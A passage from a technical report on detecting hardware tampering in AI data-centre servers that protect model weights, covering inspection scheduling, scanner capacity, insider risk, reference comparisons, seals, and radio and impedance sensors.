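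An attacker who knows the schedule can act just after an inspection and gain the full *T*/*s*, which is 90 days even against a perfect test. If they can get in twice, they can remove the implant before the next inspection, so nobody will find it.

Daily random selection removes this advantage. For the same workload, the operator would select one machine in 90 each day, or about 111 out of 10,000. The mean wait becomes *T*/*s*. This is twice as long as before if the test is perfect, but only a third longer if the test catches half of all tampering.

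| Each machine inspected about every 90 days | Mean wait, perfect test | Mean wait, test that catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates, tampering at a random moment | 45 days | 135 days |
| Fixed dates, tampering just after an inspection | 90 days | 180 days |
| Daily random selection | 90 days | 180 days |
| One random day in each quarter | 53 days | 139 days |

Under daily random selection, an implant that stays for only 30 days has a 28% chance of being in place during an inspection, compared with zero if inspections happen on fixed dates that the attacker knows. The drawback of random selection is that about 170 of the 10,000 machines would, by chance, go a whole year without an inspection.

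The schedule in the last row of the table is a good compromise. Every machine gets one inspection per quarter, on a day that nobody knows in advance. An attacker who sees a machine inspected early in the quarter still knows that it won't be inspected again until the next quarter, so the operator should keep some capacity for extra inspections of randomly chosen machines.

All these figures are for one altered machine. If an attacker alters ten, inspectors who select machines at random each day and use a perfect test will find the first altered one after nine or ten days on average.

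### Scanners, downtime and damage

If *N* machines each need *f* inspections a year and each inspection occupies a scanner for *h* hours, the number of scanners that must run around the clock is

*Nfh* / 8,760.

Inspecting 10,000 servers four times a year takes 4.6 scanners running around the clock if each inspection lasts one hour, 110 if it lasts 24 hours, and nearly 1,000 if it lasts nine days, the time estimated earlier for a CT scan of one large board. If the scanners run only 40 hours a week, the one-hour inspections take 19 scanners instead of 4.6.

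An inspection takes a server out of use for longer than the scan itself. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes eight hours to move a server's work elsewhere, take the server out, put it back and test it. With a one-hour scan, each server then loses 36 hours a year, so about 41 of the 10,000 are out of use at any time. With a 24-hour scan, the number rises to about 146. If each server costs $300,000 and lasts five years, the lost use is worth $2.5 million a year with the one-hour scan and $8.8 million with the 24-hour scan. The loss would be greater if removing one server interrupted a training run on thousands of others.

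Liquid cooling probably makes repeat inspections harder. Coolant flows through metal plates on top of the accelerators, so a technician has to disconnect the hoses without spilling anything and check for leaks afterwards. The plates also block X-rays, much as a heat sink does.

Damage could cost more than downtime. If one inspection in 1,000 ruined a server, inspecting 10,000 servers every quarter would destroy 40 a year, together worth $12 million.

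X-ray dose also limits how often an operator can inspect a machine. In the memory experiment described earlier, the manufacturer's limit was a little under 120 rad. Twenty quarterly inspections over five years would reach that limit at about 6 rad each, and a real-time X-ray machine can exceed that dose within seconds. Frequent X-rays therefore need filters and short exposures, which rules out long CT scans for most machines.

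### Inspection as an opportunity for insiders

Every inspection also gives someone with tools access to a machine. Thiergart and colleagues would keep all the hardware of the protected network in "Red Zones", areas where protected information may be present. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels could enter unescorted, and a two-person rule would apply. A two-person rule is sensible for inspections too, but expensive. If two people spend two hours on each of 40,000 inspections a year, that is about 80 full-time jobs.

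Two people can still conspire, or one can distract the other. If one inspection in 100,000 ended with a new implant, quarterly inspection of 10,000 servers would add two implants over five years. If very few servers had been tampered with at the start, inspections could increase the number. This is a strong argument for tests that leave the case closed, and for keeping the scanner inside the guarded area.

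### Comparing a machine with its own past

Before a server goes into service, the operator can record photographs, X-ray images and electrical measurements of it to use as the golden reference for later inspections. This requires no design files, and normal differences between boards don't affect the comparison. For example, the shift of 25 to 75 µm that Walker found between a board and its design would be the same in both images, so a smaller change should stand out.

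Comparing a machine with the operator's first record of it can reveal tampering by people who get access later, but not changes that a dishonest foundry or board maker made before that record. Some of the people with later access may also be able to reach the stored records, so the operator should sign the records and keep them away from the staff who service the machines.

Electrical references become outdated because transistors slow down with use. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) ran an FPGA for 535 hours at 85 °C and 20% above its normal voltage, which ages a chip much faster than ordinary use. They took all readings at 25 °C. The frequency of one sensor, a ring oscillator, fell by 2.6%. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates whose frequency depends on how fast they switch. The other sensor measured how far a signal travels along a chain of gates in a fixed time, and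 its reading fell by 44%. An alarm set at a 5% change would have gone off for the second sensor but not the first, although nobody had tampered with the chip.

More than three-quarters of each change came in the first 100 hours. An operator could therefore run new machines for a while before recording the reference, and renew it more often in the first months. But if someone tampers with a machine just before a renewal, the effects become part of the new reference. Keeping the original reference and comparing the machine with both would help.

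Temperature complicates the comparison further. When Cetin and colleagues heated and cooled another FPGA with 79 sensors, some parts of the chip sped up while others slowed down, so a single correction for the whole chip won't work. The first FPGA's built-in temperature sensor also failed during the ageing test. From 36 hours on, it returned a code that stands for −273.15 °C, and the researchers saw no alarm. A monitoring system therefore has to check both that its sensors still work and that their readings are within limits.

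Repairs disturb a reference even more than ageing does. *ImpedanceVerif* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik, 2023) argues that even soldering the same part back onto a board changes the board's impedance, because the solder and flux differ. *BackMon* (Mosavirik and Tajik) makes a similar argument about gluing a heat sink back on. Attackers would therefore struggle to hide the traces of their work, but an honest repair would also look like tampering.

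Repairs are easier to account for with X-ray images and photographs than with impedance measurements, because images show where the change is. The operator can take one image before the repair and another after it, check that only the repaired area differs, and keep the second as the new reference. An impedance measurement describes a whole power network at once, so it is much harder to distinguish the effect of a new voltage regulator from that of an implant fitted beside it.

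### Seals and enclosures

A seal is a label or coating that is visibly damaged when someone opens the case. It is cheap, and a technician can check it in seconds without switching anything off. But it raises no alarm, and a skilled attacker may be able to copy it or put it back. A switch under the lid can report an opening immediately, as long as it has power.

Hardware security modules, small computers that guard cryptographic keys, have stronger protection. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) explains that some have a mesh of fine conductors around the circuit and erase their keys if someone breaks through it. The US standard FIPS 140 has four levels, and modules at levels 3 and 4 must detect physical attacks and erase their secrets. The SL5 draft requires at least level 3 for network encryption devices but leaves open how accelerators should be protected.

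Staat and colleagues point out that such meshes are costly, hard to extend to a whole server, and impossible to reseal once opened. This makes them a poor fit for a machine that needs repairs, though they could suit a small device that the operator replaces when it fails.

### Listening for changes inside a closed case

Staat and colleagues tested radio waves as an alternative. Two antennas inside a metal case send and receive a signal that bounces off everything in it, and a moved cable or an added part changes what arrives. If *a* is the signal strength at one frequency and *b* the strength in the reference, the deviation is

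*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²).

The value at each frequency is 0 if the strength has not changed and 0.2 if it has halved or doubled. The monitor averages these values over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The researchers drilled holes in the lid of a working server and had a robot insert a needle 1 mm thick to a depth of 40 mm. They repeated the insertions for ten days while the processors alternated between idling and full load. To reduce the effect of heat and fans, they first recorded 300 normal measurements and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. With the threshold set high enough to avoid any false alarms, laboratory equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

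These are good results for such a small disturbance, and the researchers found that opening the lid has a stronger effect than inserting a needle. But all 117 holes were in the region that the antennas covered well. The needle could reach 170 holes, and if the laboratory equipment missed it at the other 53, the detection rate would be about 68%. Staat and colleagues also expect the underside of the main board to be a blind spot. More antennas could cover some of these areas.

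The false alarm rate is the bigger uncertainty. The threshold was chosen to give no false alarms on the same data used to test it, so the result does not predict the rate on new data. Even with a threshold fixed beforehand, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be statistically compatible with one every three or four days. At that rate, 10,000 servers would produce about 3,000 false alarms a day.

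Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested a desktop computer with a thinner needle and a much narrower radio band, which makes it easier to comply with radio regulations. Switching on one fan raised the false alarm rate from 0 to 83%. A higher threshold removed the false alarms, but the monitor then missed 77% of insertions. They then added a panel of 64 small reflectors that software can adjust, and tuned it until the fan hardly affected the signal. This cut missed insertions to 23% with no false alarms. They left long-term stability to future work.

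A radio monitor also needs a battery. Staat and colleagues say that any loss of power must count as a possible breach, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off. Each repair creates the same gap in monitoring, so the monitor protects a machine only between visits by technicians.

### Sensors on the chip

Impedance sensors can check a board from the inside. In *ImpedanceVerif*, a circuit on an FPGA draws current at 152 frequencies in turn, and a sensor on the same chip measures how far the voltage drops. The impedance is roughly the change in voltage divided by the change in current. A full scan takes seconds, so the operator could run one every time the machine starts.

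On an untouched board, two sets of measurements taken on different days differed by at most 1.67 milliohms. The changes below all exceeded that.

| Change to the board or chip | Largest shift in impedance |
|---|---|
| Three larger capacitors removed | 3.8 milliohms |
| Eight smaller capacitors removed | 6.0 milliohms |
| Measuring probe held near the chip | 13.7 milliohms |
| Chip package partly polished away | 18.5 milliohms |
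| Small resistor added to the power supply | 52.1 milliohms |

The experiment used a handful of small development boards at room temperature. The smallest shift was 2.3 times the normal variation, which leaves little margin for changes as the boards age. The sensor has a resolution of 1 milliohm, about ten times the impedance that an accelerator's power network may have at low frequencies, so it would better suit the smaller chips on a server board. Each separate power network needs its own sensor.

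*BackMon* tested the same approach on a 16 nm chip at four temperatures from −5 to 45 °C. The approach detected every step an attacker would take to expose the back of the chip, from switching off the fan to removing the heat spreader. But the paper attributes the changes it measured largely to the chip getting hotter, so a failed fan or a heavier workload might produce similar changes.

*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) tested the hardware closest to an accelerator, a package with three FPGA dies and stacked memory. One die checked the others through their shared power network. It distinguished a clean encryption circuit on the neighbouring die from one with a dormant Trojan, and it detected when the number of wires in use between the two dies rose from 129 to 133. Detecting such small changes is impressive, but the researchers made them all by reprogramming the FPGA, not by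 altering the package.

### Which intervals and triggers make sense?

The schedule proposed here is an inference from these calculations and experiments, and nobody has tested it on a real fleet. It starts from how long an attacker needs to do harm. If a filter limits outgoing data to 1 megabit per second, as in the example in the discussion of design, an attacker needs 93 days to send out a one-terabyte model. A perfect quarterly test would find the implant just in time. With a test that catches half of implants, the operator would need four inspections in those 93 days, or one every 23 days, for a 94% chance of finding the implant, if misses are independent. An attacker can send out a cryptographic key in less than a second, so no practical inspection interval protects it. To protect keys, the operator has to rely on sensors that respond immediately and on preventing access.

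Inspecting 10,000 servers every 23 days would mean almost 160,000 inspections a year, which is hard to justify given the handling involved. That schedule is feasible for the 50 or so most critical machines.

| Occasion | Proposed inspection |
|---|---|
| Repair, or any other opening of the case | Images before and after, compared with each other and with the reference |
| Return from transport or outside storage | The same tests as for a new delivery |
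| Broken seal, lid alarm or unexplained gap in monitoring | Out of service until someone has inspected it |
| Critical machines | About every 23 days, on dates that vary |
| All other machines | Random selection, once a year on average |

The repair trigger is probably the most worthwhile, because the machine is already out of use and someone has just had access to it. In a data centre with one hardware failure an hour, it could lead to up to 8,760 inspections a year with little extra downtime. The transport trigger covers the equipment that NIST meant SR-10 to cover.

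The operator should alternate radiographs of the critical machines with photographs and electrical checks, because taking eighty radiographs in five years would limit each one to a dose of about 1.5 rad.

At one hour per inspection, the two kinds of routine inspection in the table would keep about 1.2 scanners busy around the clock, so two scanners would leave some capacity for triggered inspections. Annual random selection would do little against a single altered server, which would stay in service for an average of one year with a perfect test and two years with a test that catches half of altered servers. If an attacker had altered 100 servers, inspectors would find the first in about four days on average with the perfect test and eight days with the weaker one.

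When an inspection confirms tampering, the operator should immediately check every machine that the same technicians serviced or that received parts from the same shipment, using a test chosen to detect that specific change.
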